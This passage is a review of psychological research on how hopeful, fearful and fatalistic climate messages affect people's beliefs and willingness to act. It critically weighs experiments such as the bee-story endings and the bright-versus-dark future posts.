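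Few researchers have followed people for longer. Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025), in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change longitudinally predicts low pro‐environmental behaviour*, asked Germans to estimate how likely various harms from climate change were, showed them the scientific forecast for each, and let them revise their estimates. A forecast milder than someone had expected counted as good news. People who adjusted more to good news than to bad reported slightly less environmentally friendly behaviour four weeks later, even after the researchers accounted for participants' initial behaviour.

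The difference was tiny, explaining about 1% of the variation among 407 people. A study of 109 people, which measured behaviour only once, found no such relationship. More importantly, Kube and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to accept good news more readily. People may be quicker to believe that things are not so bad because they already don't want to change how they live.

### When someone else has a solution

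In the complacency path, people relax because the danger seems smaller. News that engineers will remove carbon dioxide from the air could also make people relax because they think someone else is dealing with the problem, even if they still believe that unchecked warming would be disastrous. Kube and colleagues mention research on diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to act when they believe that others have the situation under control. For example, a bystander who thinks an injury is serious may still walk on after seeing an ambulance arrive.

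Critics worry that geoengineering, meaning large engineering projects to counter climate change, such as carbon removal, will discourage people from cutting emissions. But one small experiment found that people who supported geoengineering more strongly were no less willing to help in other ways. In *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior*, MacKinnon, Davis and Arnocky (2022) gave 140 North Americans an article that either was optimistic about the environment or claimed it was too late to do anything. Stronger supporters of geoengineering were more likely to donate their study payment to WWF (r = 0.30) and had stronger intentions to buy green products (r = 0.49). They were neither more nor less likely to sign up for an environmental group.

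This counts against the idea that people divide into those who want technology to save them and those who want to help. It does not show how people respond when they learn about a technological fix. People who care about the climate may support every proposed solution and still feel a little less need to cut emissions once they hear that machines can remove the carbon. To find out, researchers would have to tell a random half of participants about carbon removal and then ask everyone about cutting emissions. MacKinnon and colleagues instead varied how optimistic an article was. People who felt more optimistic also supported geoengineering more, but so few people donated (17) that the experiment provides little evidence about whether optimism changes giving.

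Good news about technology may also help with people who would otherwise reject a warning. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes an experiment in which some articles about global warming ended with apocalyptic consequences and others with possible solutions, such as inventions that reduce emissions. Readers of the solutions were more open to believing that global warming exists, and had more faith that science could solve it. That added faith will trouble anyone worried about complacency. But people who deny the problem have no will to act that good news could weaken, so the same ending might help persuade sceptics while making people who are already alarmed less likely to act.

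### Permission to ease off

Good news can also give people a sensible reason to do less, without changing how they feel. Chiancone and colleagues express this with a formula. A person should contribute to a shared project if δB > c, where δ is the amount by which her contribution raises the chance of success, B is the benefit to her if the project succeeds, and c is what she gives up by contributing.

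Suppose a climate law is worth €10,000 to a volunteer, and a weekend of campaigning costs her the equivalent of €100 in time and trouble. She should campaign if she thinks her weekend raises the law's chance of passing by more than one percentage point. If she believes the law is doomed, she sees no chance of making a difference and stays at home. If she learns that the vote will be close, she may think her weekend raises the chance by two points, which makes it worth €200 to her. If she then learns that the law is certain to pass, her weekend again makes no difference, and she can stay at home with a clear conscience.

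Good news should motivate people who think a cause is hopeless and demotivate those who come to think it has already won. This may be one reason experiments disagree. In *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an optimistic message increased people's support for measures against the virus, apparently by making them less fatalistic. Such a message may not have the same effect on an audience that is already confident.

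Hardly anyone can believe that her own effort changes the outcome of climate change by a whole percentage point. Chiancone and colleagues point out that a purely calculating person would therefore never contribute, whatever the news. But people have other motives. Someone who likes to do what others are doing may join in when she hears that many people are contributing, and a good team player may want to share in the success. The same news might lead a less public-spirited person to leave the work to others.

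Young people interviewed for *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people* disagreed about the effect of good news. One thought that people who hear a hopeful message would probably feel that "things are already getting better" and be less inclined to change anything themselves. Another needed some sign of progress to continue. This person complained of trying really hard and seeing only bad news, and asked, "So why do I keep trying?"

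Whether progress encourages people may depend on whether they think someone like them caused it. Hornsey and Fielding's readers learned that emissions had stopped growing, which does not by itself show that their efforts, or anyone's, had helped. *Increasing climate efficacy is not a surefire means to promoting climate commitment* describes an experiment by Jugert and colleagues (2016) in which people read about young Germans working together to promote low-carbon transport. Those who read that the group had increased the use of electric vehicles had more collective efficacy and self-efficacy than those who read that it had not. The experiment had no neutral group, so the report of failure may have discouraged people more than the report of success encouraged them.

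A large enough victory could also send a whole movement home. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests may be an example.

### Should warnings come with assurances?

Some critics think that climate scientists and journalists already reassure people too much. Policy@Manchester (2015) published an article attacking the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, for stressing that the world could limit warming to 2 °C at manageable cost and with little harm to economic growth. The article called these statements "dangerously misleading" because they suggested that a gradual move away from fossil fuels would be enough, when the target required immediate and revolutionary change.

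Nick Gottlieb of Simon Fraser University argues more broadly in *Hope vs Hopium* that the emphasis on hope encourages communicators to follow troubling research with assurances that progress is happening and that economics makes the switch to clean energy inevitable. He says the switch is far from inevitable and that governments could easily undo what little progress there has been. He also considers it paternalistic for scientists and reporters to soften their language to avoid scaring the public.

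Scientists who offer this kind of encouragement are easy to find. In a review of the year on Skeptical Science, Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University welcomed the falling price of renewable energy and thought that this alone might keep emissions below one of the standard scenarios. A reader who takes "this alone" literally could conclude that the market will solve much of the problem. The review also listed plenty of bad news, including the lack of progress on policy.

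Gottlieb and the Manchester article partly make a factual claim. If an assurance is false or exaggerated, communicators should leave it out whether or not it makes people complacent. The experiments matter only when the good news is true, and then there is an equally strong argument for reporting it. The MIT Press Reader's *Don’t Let Climate Fatalism Become a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* gives the example of RCP8.5, a worst-case scenario that climate modellers have often used but that is now implausible. Headlines based on it lead the public to assume that it is the most likely future. Most participants in Chiancone and colleagues' quiz also underestimated the world's progress. A communicator who hides good news to keep people motivated would be relying on these mistakes, and could lose their trust when they find out.

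Maskell draws the more moderate lesson from Hornsey and Fielding that frightening messages can keep people's sense of urgency alive if they do not exaggerate and they include concrete ways to act. The need for concrete ways to act also points to a weakness in judging hopeful messages by bare progress reports. Hornsey and Fielding described a trend in emissions, and Chiancone and colleagues corrected people's answers to a quiz. Neither message asked readers to do anything or explained how people like them had brought about the progress.

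In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) tested good news both with and without such an explanation. They recruited about 6,000 Americans who accepted that humans cause climate change but did not know that their government had made substantial progress on it in 2022. Everyone watched a short video about rising temperatures and the emissions cuts the world needs. Some also learned about the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in US history, and heard that the country still needed major further cuts.

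News of the law on its own increased people's belief that the government responds to citizens by only 0.07 standard deviations, and it had no effect on what they did. So it did not make them complacent, perhaps partly because they heard in the video how much remained to be done.

Half of those who learned about the law then watched a five-minute cartoon about Annie, a young woman whose dog dies in a heatwave. She is angry and hopeless until an elderly man persuades her to help organise a climate march. Thousands come, and the march becomes part of a national movement that forces the government to pass a climate law. Adding this story strengthened the belief that government responds to citizens by a further 0.5 standard deviations. It also increased donations to climate lobbying groups by 19% and made people 54% more likely to look for information about nearby marches, though it did not detectably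 increase emails to Congress.

This is good evidence that people can become more willing to act even after hearing about real progress. It is weaker evidence that crediting citizens caused the increase, because the cartoon also made viewers sadder and angrier, and Page and colleagues did not show anyone an equally moving story in which the march achieved nothing.

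## How hope can raise the will to act

Annie has no hope at the start of the cartoon, and by the end she has helped to organise a march. Psychologists who study hope would probably say that the elderly man showed her a route to a climate law and made her feel able to follow it. If they are right, hope can move people because it includes some idea of what to do, and hearing that emissions have stopped growing does not give people that idea.

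### What psychologists mean by hope

The psychologist Richard Lazarus treated hope as an emotion that people feel when their situation is bad and the outcome is uncertain, and would not need if they never faced difficulty. Velautham (2022) explains in the University of California, Berkeley doctoral dissertation *Four Short Experimental Interventions That Increase Hope* that Lazarus saw hope as both a desire to be in a different situation and a wish for something unlikely to come true.

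Hope in Lazarus's sense requires both a danger and a chance of escaping it, so a message could in principle make people more hopeful without reassuring them. Suppose Maria wants the government to close its coal plants. If she learns that it already has, she may feel relieved, but she no longer needs to hope. If she learns that the plants will certainly stay open, she has no reason to hope that they will close.

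Lazarus's kind of hope does not have to lead to action. A farmer can hope for rain without doing anything about it. The psychologist C. R. Snyder tied hope more closely to action by defining it as a way of thinking about a goal. A hopeful person sees at least one route to the goal, which Snyder called pathways thinking, and feels able and motivated to take it, which he called agency. He expected each to strengthen the other, and he expected hopeful people to look for another route when something blocks the first.

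Seeing a route is close to what Witte calls response efficacy, and agency overlaps with self-efficacy. The main difference is that agency also includes some drive to start. A person can be sure that letters work and that she could write one, but still feel no particular urge to do it.

Snyder developed his theory for therapy, where the goal usually belongs to one person, such as recovering from an illness. Velautham describes two criticisms of applying it to climate change. Snyder defines a goal so loosely that buying a cup of coffee counts as much as saving a life, and his theory barely covers problems that nobody can solve alone. His idea of collective hope partly answers the second criticism. In collective hope, a large group shares a goal and believes it can reach it, a belief also known as collective efficacy.

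### From a hopeful message to a letter

Tom thinks politicians throw letters away, but the ending about the coal plants could make him hopeful in Snyder's sense. It gives him a goal, closing the plants, and a way to reach it, since voters' letters have worked before. A letter is also quick to write, so he feels able to contribute. He begins to think the plants might really close, and he wants to help close them.

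Hope might also help Tom persist. If parliament postpones the vote, a hopeful person would probably look for another way to close the plants, perhaps by going to the regional government. Someone who wrote only because he was frightened might conclude that he had tried and failed.

But Tom might write the letter only because he now thinks letters work. His new belief would then cause both the hope and the letter, and researchers would find that hopeful people write more letters even though hope caused none of them.

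Researchers would struggle to test whether the feeling of hope matters, because they would need to make people more hopeful without changing what they believe about the solution. By Snyder's definition this is almost impossible, since hope consists largely of those beliefs. The distinction between the feeling and the beliefs may not matter much to a campaigner as long as her message works, but it does matter if she is choosing between inspiring music and a dull explanation of how the last vote was won.

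According to *Can you picture it?* (Troy, Norman and colleagues, 2024), Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart's work from 2016 onwards has found that messages about how individuals and organisations can respond to climate change produce more hope than messages about its threats, and that more hopeful people have stronger intentions to act. The paper also cites their 2016 study as evidence that fear motivates climate action, so campaigners do not have to choose between the two emotions.

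The first finding compares messages about responses with messages about threats. Threatening messages may reduce hope, so part of the difference could come from that reduction. The second finding is a correlation between people's feelings and their intentions, so it doesn't show whether the feelings affected the intentions.

### Hope that helps and hope that excuses

People can feel hopeful about the climate without having a plan to protect it. The psychologist Ojala, who studied young people in Sweden, linked different kinds of hope to different ways of coping with worry. Some students denied the problem or kept it at a distance, and their hope was wishful thinking. Others, whose hope Ojala called constructive, looked for things they could do, or accepted that the problem was serious and took heart from signs that society was beginning to deal with it. Velautham reports that the students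 with constructive hope were more inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways.

Ojala found that students who coped mainly by looking for things to do tended to report lower well-being. They mostly knew about household actions, such as changing light bulbs, which were often their parents' decision and far too small for the problem. This is a reason to be careful with hopeful messages that consist of tips for individuals.

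Ojala included trust in others as part of constructive hope. A student might trust scientists to invent something useful, or the government to act. Critics have complained that this comes close to blind faith in technology. Believing that scientists will find a solution could encourage one student to support them and another to stop thinking about the problem.

The American survey that Undark used to illustrate constructive and false hope also distinguished two kinds of doubt. In December 2013, 1,310 adults rated how much they agreed with 21 statements about why climate change could or could not be reduced. They also said which climate policies they supported, and how likely they would be to take each of 14 political actions, such as signing a petition, if someone they liked and respected asked them to.

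| Belief | Example | Correlation with political intentions | Correlation with policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion. | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of it, so we need not worry. | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act. | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late to do anything. | −0.43 | −0.40 |

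People who were hopeful about humanity intended to do a little more, and so did people who doubted that others would act. The link between constructive hope and political intentions was also stronger among people with more constructive doubt. The researchers suggested that it may be motivating to think both that we could solve the problem and that too few people are trying. This fits Lazarus's view that hope depends on uncertainty. It also suggests that a speaker can offer hope without hiding how badly things are going.

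These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.19 means that constructive hope accounts for less than 4% of the variation in people's political intentions. The two negative beliefs are much more strongly related to inaction, but this is partly because of how the researchers worded them. At least two of the three statements about false hope begin by saying that we don't need to worry about climate change. People who agree with that will naturally be less willing to sign petitions, whatever they think about nature or technology.

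The measure of fatalistic doubt has a similar problem. One of its four statements is that it is too late, but another is that humans can't affect global warming "because you can't fight Mother Nature". Someone who thinks that warming is a natural cycle could agree with the latter without feeling despair. The survey left out only people who were very or extremely sure that warming was not happening, so milder sceptics remained.

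People who scored high on fatalistic doubt also tended to score high on false hope (r = 0.64). This may be because both scales partly measured a belief that climate change is not our responsibility. The correlation would be strange if the fatalistic doubt scale mainly measured despair, because a person who thinks all is lost should not also think there is nothing to worry about.

### Are people active because they are hopeful?

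Even with perfect questions, a survey like this could not show that hope leads to action. People may become hopeful because they act.

Suppose 100 people join a campaign because their friends ask them to, and 100 similar people don't. At the start, everyone rates their hope at 4 out of 7. After a month of meeting other volunteers, the campaigners rate theirs at 5. A survey would find that campaigners are one point more hopeful than the others, even though none of them joined because of hope. A message that raised the public's hope by one point might not recruit anyone.

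Interviewers at a climate march asked dozens of participants what made them hopeful that global warming could be reduced. Some pointed to actions and policies already under way. Others said they had not felt hopeful until they arrived and saw how many people felt the same way. A third group was not hopeful and marched out of a sense of duty. A survey taken after the march would probably have counted the first two groups as hopeful activists, even though hope could have brought only the first group there.

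In April 2013, a national survey used an open question to ask Americans who accepted that the world was warming what made them hopeful. The most common answer was that they were not hopeful (17%), followed by others making an effort (16%) and others becoming more aware of the problem (15%). Science and technology came up in 10% of answers. People who go to climate meetings see much more of other people's efforts than people who don't, so they have more to be hopeful about.

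Hope and action may also have a common cause. In all four of her experiments, Velautham found that people who more firmly accepted that climate change was real were also more hopeful about solving it, with correlations of around 0.5 in the three larger experiments. Accepting the problem also gives people a reason to act, so hope and action could be correlated even if hope does not cause action.

Researchers could better test whether hope leads to action by measuring hope first and action some months later, since the later action could not have caused the earlier hope. But many of the hopeful people would already have been active for years, and that past activity might explain both their hope and their later action. The best test is to make a random half of participants more hopeful and see whether they do more than the other half, which requires a message that reliably raises hope.

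### Can a short message make people hopeful?

Velautham tried four ways of raising hope, each based on Snyder's theory. Participants rated their hope about solving climate change on a nine-point scale before and after a short task.

| Task | People | Hope before | Hope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking nine personal actions, such as flying less, by how likely one was to take them | 108 | 6.12 | 6.25 |
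| Guessing figures about a large-scale solution, then seeing the true ones | 226 | 6.31 | 6.54 |
| Reading how a Texas wind-power business survived its setbacks | 257 | 5.98 | 6.15 |
| Choosing eight solutions from a list of 15 with a partner | 48 | 6.59 | 6.92 |

Hope rose with every task, but not by much. The effect sizes for the first three were between 0.10 and 0.19. The rise was larger for the fourth (about 0.4 by the same calculation), but only 48 Berkeley students did that task.

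In the second task, some of the true figures were better than people expected. The typical participant guessed that 15% of Americans had recently cut down on meat or given it up, but the true figure was 60%. Learning this could support collective hope by showing that many others are already contributing.

Velautham did not include a group that answered the questions twice without doing any task. Some of these small increases could come from participants guessing what she wanted, or from answering twice.

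The wind-power experiment allows a better comparison because Velautham randomly assigned participants to different versions of the story. Some read about the founder, Jay Carter Sr., and his son, while others read about the company with no people named. Hope rose by 0.25 points among those who read about the founder and by 0.08 among those who read about the company. Both groups read a success story and answered the same questions, so the difference is less likely to come from participants guessing the study's purpose. Extra details about exploding turbines and falling blades had no detectable effect on hope.

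Hope also rose without any overall fall in acceptance of climate change, and acceptance increased slightly in two of the experiments. This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that talking about solutions makes people take the problem less seriously. But a complacent person can accept that a problem exists without finding it urgent.

None of the four experiments measured climate action. In the wind-power study, people's general willingness to help others rose from 5.63 to 5.73 out of 7, but this measure also had no untreated comparison group. The experiments suggest that a few minutes of information about solutions can raise hope a little, at least for a few minutes.

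### Pictures of a bright future

Troy and colleagues measured intentions to act and registered their predictions in advance. In October 2022, they randomly assigned 382 Americans to read one of four blog posts. One described a dark future in 2040, in which people had failed to come together and floods, heat and disease had got worse. Another described a bright future in which people had succeeded, burning fossil fuels was illegal, rivers and animals had legal protection, and farming had changed to help local ecosystems. The third described the dark future and then the bright one, and the fourth was about washing hands.

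Everyone then rated their feelings and how likely they were to take climate action over the next year. The averages below are out of 7.

| Post | Fear | Hope | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark future | 3.88 | 2.52 | 4.20 |
| Bright future | 2.07 | 3.99 | 3.78 |
| Dark, then bright | 3.21 | 3.09 | 3.68 |
| Handwashing | 1.63 | 3.55 | 3.65 |

The post about a bright climate future produced far more hope than the one about a dark future, but not reliably more than the post about handwashing. Most of the gap between the two climate posts therefore came from the dark one making people less hopeful. If Troy and colleagues had compared only those two, the bright post would have seemed to raise hope much more than it did, so it matters what a hopeful message is compared with.

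The bright post raised hope among people who already had above-average confidence that society could deal with climate change. It made no clear difference for everyone else. It also led readers to argue with it in their heads more than the handwashing post did, especially if they doubted that society or the government could act. This is not a very fair comparison, since few people object to washing their hands. The bright post did not provoke reliably more disagreement than the dark one.

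None of the posts clearly changed intentions. Readers of the bright post scored only 0.13 points higher than readers of the handwashing post (d of about 0.08). With about 95 people in each group, the bright post's true effect could have been anywhere from slightly harmful to moderately helpful. Readers of the dark post scored highest (d of about 0.3), but differences at least as large as those among the four groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the posts had no effect (p = 0.07).

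Troy and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their experiment confirmed the value of dark messages, because the dark post had a positive indirect effect on intentions through fear. That conclusion is too strong, because the combined post also had an indirect effect through fear, of about 0.47 points for a reader with average confidence in collective action, yet its readers were only 0.03 points more willing to act than people who had read about handwashing. Either something else in the post cancelled nearly all of the benefit of fear, or the benefit was smaller than estimated. The same caution applies to hope, which was also associated with stronger intentions.

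Snyder's theory may explain why the bright post achieved so little. The post described a goal in detail and said people would reach it by coming together, but it did not explain how anyone would get fossil fuels banned or what the reader could do about it. People who already believed in collective action could perhaps imagine a route themselves, which would explain why only they became more hopeful. Troy and colleagues had expected the post to help people imagine a better world, but it did not do that either.

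The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen similarly argues that people act on an attractive picture of the future when they compare it with the obstacles in the way and still think they are likely to succeed. On this view, to move people to act, the bright post needed to describe the obstacles between now and 2040 and explain why people could overcome them. That would have made it less pleasant to read and more like the ending about the coal plants.

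### Does doomism cause inaction?

The argument against spreading doomism, the belief that it is too late to prevent catastrophe, is that people have no reason to try if they think nothing anyone does can change the outcome. Witte's theory predicts that they will respond with avoidance, and in Snyder's terms a person who sees no route to a goal cannot be hopeful. Velautham makes a political version of the argument, saying that people who used to deny climate change now say it is real but too big to do anything about. Either claim gives the public a reason to leave things as they are.

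For climate change, the belief that it is too late is also mistaken, because preventing further warming can still save a great deal even after the world misses a target. This is reason enough not to tell people otherwise, whatever the effect on their behaviour.

Mann also claims that doomism causes inaction, but people repeat this claim more confidently than the evidence warrants. The 2013 survey found that people with more fatalistic doubt had weaker political intentions. But as the statement about Mother Nature shows, some of those people may have been sceptics who never wanted action.

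Inaction could also cause fatalism. Someone who doesn't want to stop flying may find it comforting to believe that stopping would make no difference. In that case, convincing them that it is not too late might not change their behaviour, since they could find another excuse.

Experiments can separate these possibilities, but the ones described so far don't quite do so. The COVID-19 study randomized who saw the optimistic message, not how fatalistic people were, so something else in the message may have increased support. MacKinnon and colleagues compared their "too late" article only with an optimistic one, so any difference could have come from the optimism.

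The dark post in Troy and colleagues' experiment partly tests the broader claim that bleak messages paralyse people. It was the most frightening of the four posts and left readers the least hopeful, but it did not make them less willing to act than the post about handwashing did. This is evidence against treating every bleak message as doomism. It is weaker evidence about doomism itself, because the post described what would happen if people failed to come together, which implies that they still could.

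The experiment also included few people who were close to despair. The average rating of collective efficacy was 5.1 out of 7, and Troy and colleagues acknowledge that they learned little about people who rated it 1 or 2. If bleak messages paralyse anyone, it is probably these people, and an online sample of mostly confident Americans would not reveal it. People this pessimistic may be uncommon, though. When the national survey of April 2013 asked Americans who accepted global warming what made them doubt that it could be reduced, only 6% of answers were that it was too late. A quarter were that people didn't care enough or wouldn't change.

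The marchers who came out of duty are another problem for the simple argument. They acted without hope, perhaps because they thought marching was right or did not want to let others down. They do not prove that committed doomists would march, since people can lack hope without being certain of failure. But they show that some people can act without the encouragement that many communicators consider essential.

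It is therefore reasonable to think that believing it is too late discourages some people, but researchers have not established how many, or by how much. Campaigners also have reason to look beyond doomism, because many more people doubted that their fellow citizens would act than thought it was too late. Telling the doubters that there is still time would not address their concern. They would need evidence that other people are willing to act, and some idea of what they could achieve together.

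## Experiments that change only the ending

Many of the messages described so far differ in several ways at once, so readers may have responded to something other than the hopeful or gloomy last lines. To test the ending more directly, researchers can give everyone the same warning and change only how it ends. *Optimistic vs. Pessimistic Endings in Climate Change Appeals* (Morris, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2020) reports three such experiments, all with the same story about bees.

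### A story about bees

The narrator, Leigh-Kathryn Bonner, is a 26-year-old beekeeper in North Carolina who puts hives on city rooftops. She says that every third bite of food people eat depends on honeybees, and that American beekeepers lost half their bees in 2012. Springs have become so short and summers so hot that the bees can't find enough nectar, and she blames climate change for much of this. The versions differ only after this point.

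| Ending | What the narrator says |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | Younger beekeepers speak up about climate change. Millennials want to make a difference, and "we will do something about that!" |
| Pessimistic | We keep losing bees. Without them, we could feed ourselves for about four years before our world crumbled. If we go on without doing something about climate change, we will be in very big trouble. |
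| Fatalistic | We keep losing bees, and without them we have about four years of food. Whatever we do about climate change, it is too late to turn things around. |

The pessimistic ending adds a frightening claim about food that the optimistic one lacks, so the two differ in how severe they make the threat sound as well as in tone. The claim is also false, because wheat, rice and maize don't need bees. A campaigner who repeated it would risk her credibility.

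The optimistic ending is a weak example of a hope message because it says that young people are determined to act, but not what they will do or why it would work. A reader of Bonner's age might feel included in "we", while a 70-year-old might conclude that young people have the problem under control.

In the pessimistic ending, trouble comes only if people don't change what they are doing, so this ending is much closer to Thunberg's speech than to doomism. Stanley Kramer's 1959 film about nuclear war, *On the Beach*, similarly closes on a banner saying that there is still time. These experiments therefore mainly compare vague encouragement with a sharp warning that people could still heed.

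### How dangerous the readers thought climate change was

In the first experiment, 200 Americans read the story with either the optimistic or the pessimistic ending. They rated, from 0 to 7, how much risk global warming poses to human health, safety or prosperity. The average was 5.66 after the pessimistic ending and 5.20 after the optimistic one. The standard deviation was about 1.9, so the difference is about 0.24 standard deviations (d = 0.24). It narrowly misses the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

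Morris and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 449 people and a video of Bonner telling her story. The versions of the video differed only in the last six seconds, but participants also read the last two parts of the written story afterwards, so the test involved more than the change to the film. The averages were 5.56 and 5.17 (d = 0.23, p = 0.032).

Combining the two experiments gives a d of about 0.24, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.39. This is fairly good evidence that the pessimistic ending made climate change seem more dangerous than the optimistic ending did. But no participants read the story with a neutral ending or without an ending, so it is unclear which ending made the difference, as with Hornsey and Fielding's messages about emissions.

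Participants also rated the story as more emotionally intense when it had the pessimistic ending, by 0.45 standard deviations for the article and 0.29 for the video. Morris and colleagues attributed about two thirds of the difference in perceived risk to this intensity. Like other estimates of indirect effects, theirs is less certain than the difference itself, because people who already worry about the climate will probably find a story about dying bees more intense.

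They also concluded that gloomy endings work best on people who are usually unconcerned, such as conservatives. Their evidence is that emotional intensity and perceived risk were more strongly correlated among conservatives than among liberals. This evidence has the same weakness, and only about 45 of the article's readers were conservatives. The paper is also inconsistent about people's wider values, naming individualists and people who favour hierarchy as the most affected in one place and their opposites, communitarians and egalitarians, in another.

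### Whether readers thought their own actions mattered

For the third experiment, Morris and colleagues recruited 1,115 people from a nationally representative American panel and added the fatalistic ending. This time the main question was how much people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 4, that "my actions have an influence on climate change". This is close to response efficacy, but covers only what one person can do alone.

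The ending made no detectable difference (p = 0.761). The published statistics imply that no two groups differed by more than about 0.05 standard deviations. With about 370 people in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.14, so the true differences were probably smaller than 0.2.

Morris and colleagues nevertheless wrote that pessimistic endings "actually increase people's belief that their own individual behavior matters". They based this on an indirect effect. Both gloomy endings made the story more intense, and people who found it more intense agreed more strongly that their actions had an influence. Multiplying the estimates for these two steps gave an indirect effect of 0.09 points for the pessimistic ending and 0.10 for the fatalistic one.

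But the groups' averages were practically the same, so the gloomy endings did not increase this belief overall. People who already think their actions matter may be more easily moved by climate stories.

The result is more interesting as a test of doomism. People who had just read that it was too late, whatever anyone did, were as likely as other participants to say that their actions influence the climate. If a single fatalistic sentence made people feel powerless, they should have been less likely to say so.

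One reason for caution about this result is that the participants may hardly have noticed the difference between the endings. When the researchers asked whether the story had ended on a positive or negative note, with lower scores meaning more negative, the average was 4.52 for the optimistic ending, 3.36 for the pessimistic ending and 2.98 for the fatalistic ending. In the experiment with 200 readers, the gap between optimistic and pessimistic had been more than twice as wide, at 4.63 against 1.92.

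The question also doesn't rule out fatalism. A person can believe that her flights warm the planet slightly and that disaster is coming whether or not she flies. To find out whether "too late" discourages people, the experimenters would have had to ask whether anyone could still prevent the disaster, or give participants something to do and count how many did it. None of the three experiments measured what participants did or intended to do.

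### When a dire ending makes people doubt the science

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which some articles on global warming ended with apocalyptic consequences and others with possible solutions, supports the opposite conclusion. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then at the University of California, Berkeley, reported it in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They argued that dire warnings threaten a belief many people hold dear, that the world is fair. Children who suffer from warming they did nothing to cause don't deserve it. People can either admit that the world is unjust or protect their belief by deciding that the warming isn't real.

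Feinberg and Willer first measured how strongly 97 Berkeley students believed in a just world. The students rated statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice", according to the Association for Psychological Science. They all then read the same facts from the IPCC, followed by one of the two endings. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism about climate change and the ending with solutions reduced it. Students with a weak belief in a just world showed no such pattern.

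In a second experiment, researchers tried to change the belief itself. Kaplan reports in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences. Half worked on sentences like "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest on sentences like "Often, justice will not prevail". They all then watched two advertisements by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. In one, a train races towards a small girl. In the other, anxious children imitate a ticking clock while describing the devastation to come.

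People who unscrambled the sentences about justice prevailing ended up 29% more sceptical and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint. This supports the idea that a belief in fairness makes people resist frightening messages. But the experiment did not test endings, because everyone watched the same advertisements. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the margin of error on the effect size d would also be nearly 0.6 either way, larger than most effects in this field.

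In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), including Feinberg, called Feinberg and Willer's original studies underpowered, meaning too small to detect realistic effects reliably. They also noted that public opinion on climate change had shifted since 2011. They proposed several replications with a total of 6,860 people, about 48 times as many as in the two original experiments. The original results therefore justify looking for backlash among people who believe in a just world, but they don't establish that it happens.

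These results also seem to conflict with the bee experiments, where a gloomier ending made people take the danger more seriously, but the endings were different. Feinberg and Willer's hopeful articles described technologies that could reduce carbon emissions, while Bonner only said that young people were keen to act. Willer and colleagues describe the pessimistic endings from 2011 as "dire and unsolvable", while Bonner's implied that people could still avoid the trouble. Both sets of results would make sense if people accept a grave warning when they can see a way out and are more tempted to deny it when they can't, which Witte's theory predicts.

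The fatalistic ending about bees could have been a good test of this explanation. If the explanation is right, readers who believed strongly in a just world should have become more sceptical after learning that it was too late. For the national sample, Morris and colleagues report emotional intensity and people's belief in their own influence, but not whether people doubted climate change.

Even if dire messages put off sceptics, campaigners may sometimes have good reasons to use them. Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund told Kaplan that strong messages help activate people who already agree. He said the group was using a similar advertisement to send a message to Congress, and would think differently about a $50 million campaign to change sceptics' minds.

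### Fear first, then hope

A frightening message with a hopeful ending puts fear before hope, and the communication researcher Robin Nabi thinks this order matters. In *Emotional Flow in Persuasive Health Messages* (2015), she argued that researchers had concentrated too much on single emotions, especially fear, and should study how people's feelings change over the course of a message. She called this change emotional flow.

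A fear appeal with an efficacy statement already has such a flow. The threat frightens people and gives them a reason to keep listening. When they then learn how to avoid the danger, some of their fear gives way to hope. Nabi and Myrick (2019), in *Uplifting Fear Appeals*, suggested that researchers had overlooked this because they treated fear as the emotion that makes fear appeals work, although the efficacy statement probably produces hope.

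On this view, as on Lazarus's, hope should be stronger after a serious threat. An experiment on human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes genital warts, gives this some support. In *Hope in the Depths of Despair*, participants read about the infection and then about how well the vaccine works. People who thought the vaccine was effective were more hopeful, and this relationship was stronger among those who felt more threatened. More hopeful people also had stronger intentions to protect themselves. But everyone read about the threat first, so the experiment doesn't show that the order mattered.

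In *Framing Climate Change* (Nabi, Gustafson and Jensen, 2018), some participants first read about the threat of climate change and others did not. Everyone then read about a climate policy, described either by what people would gain from it or by what they would lose without it. Descriptions of gains produced more hope, and participants who felt more hope tended to support the policy more and be more willing to campaign for it.

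Nabi and her colleagues concluded that putting emotions in sequence helps, and called their experiment an "inaugural test" of emotional flow. The experiment can show whether hope works better after fear than without it. To show that fear should come first, they would have needed a version with the hopeful part before the threat.

*Exploring the Sequencing Effects of Fear-Hope Appeals on Promoting MMR Vaccination* reports an experiment on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in which 386 people watched a video that moved either from fear to hope or from hope to fear. Those who ended on hope had stronger intentions to become active on the issue, but only among people who considered it highly relevant to them.

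The researchers also asked about the beliefs in Witte's model. People who saw the frightening part first thought measles was more serious (d of about 0.26). The order made no detectable difference to how likely people thought they were to catch it, whether they thought the vaccine worked, or whether they felt able to protect themselves. This is surprising if the hopeful part works best at the end because it leaves people feeling more capable. Perhaps the frightening scenes had more force before people had heard about a solution.

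Both videos contained the same two emotions, so the experiment can't show whether adding hope helps. A video that was frightening throughout might have done better or worse than either.

*Awesome, Awful* (2024) describes a larger experiment that included messages with only one mood. Its 979 American participants watched videos about coral reefs or forests. Some saw only the beauty of nature, some saw only the damage people do to it, and others saw both, in either order. A control group saw neither. The researchers used real clips from nature programmes, with facts and suitable music, according to their account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

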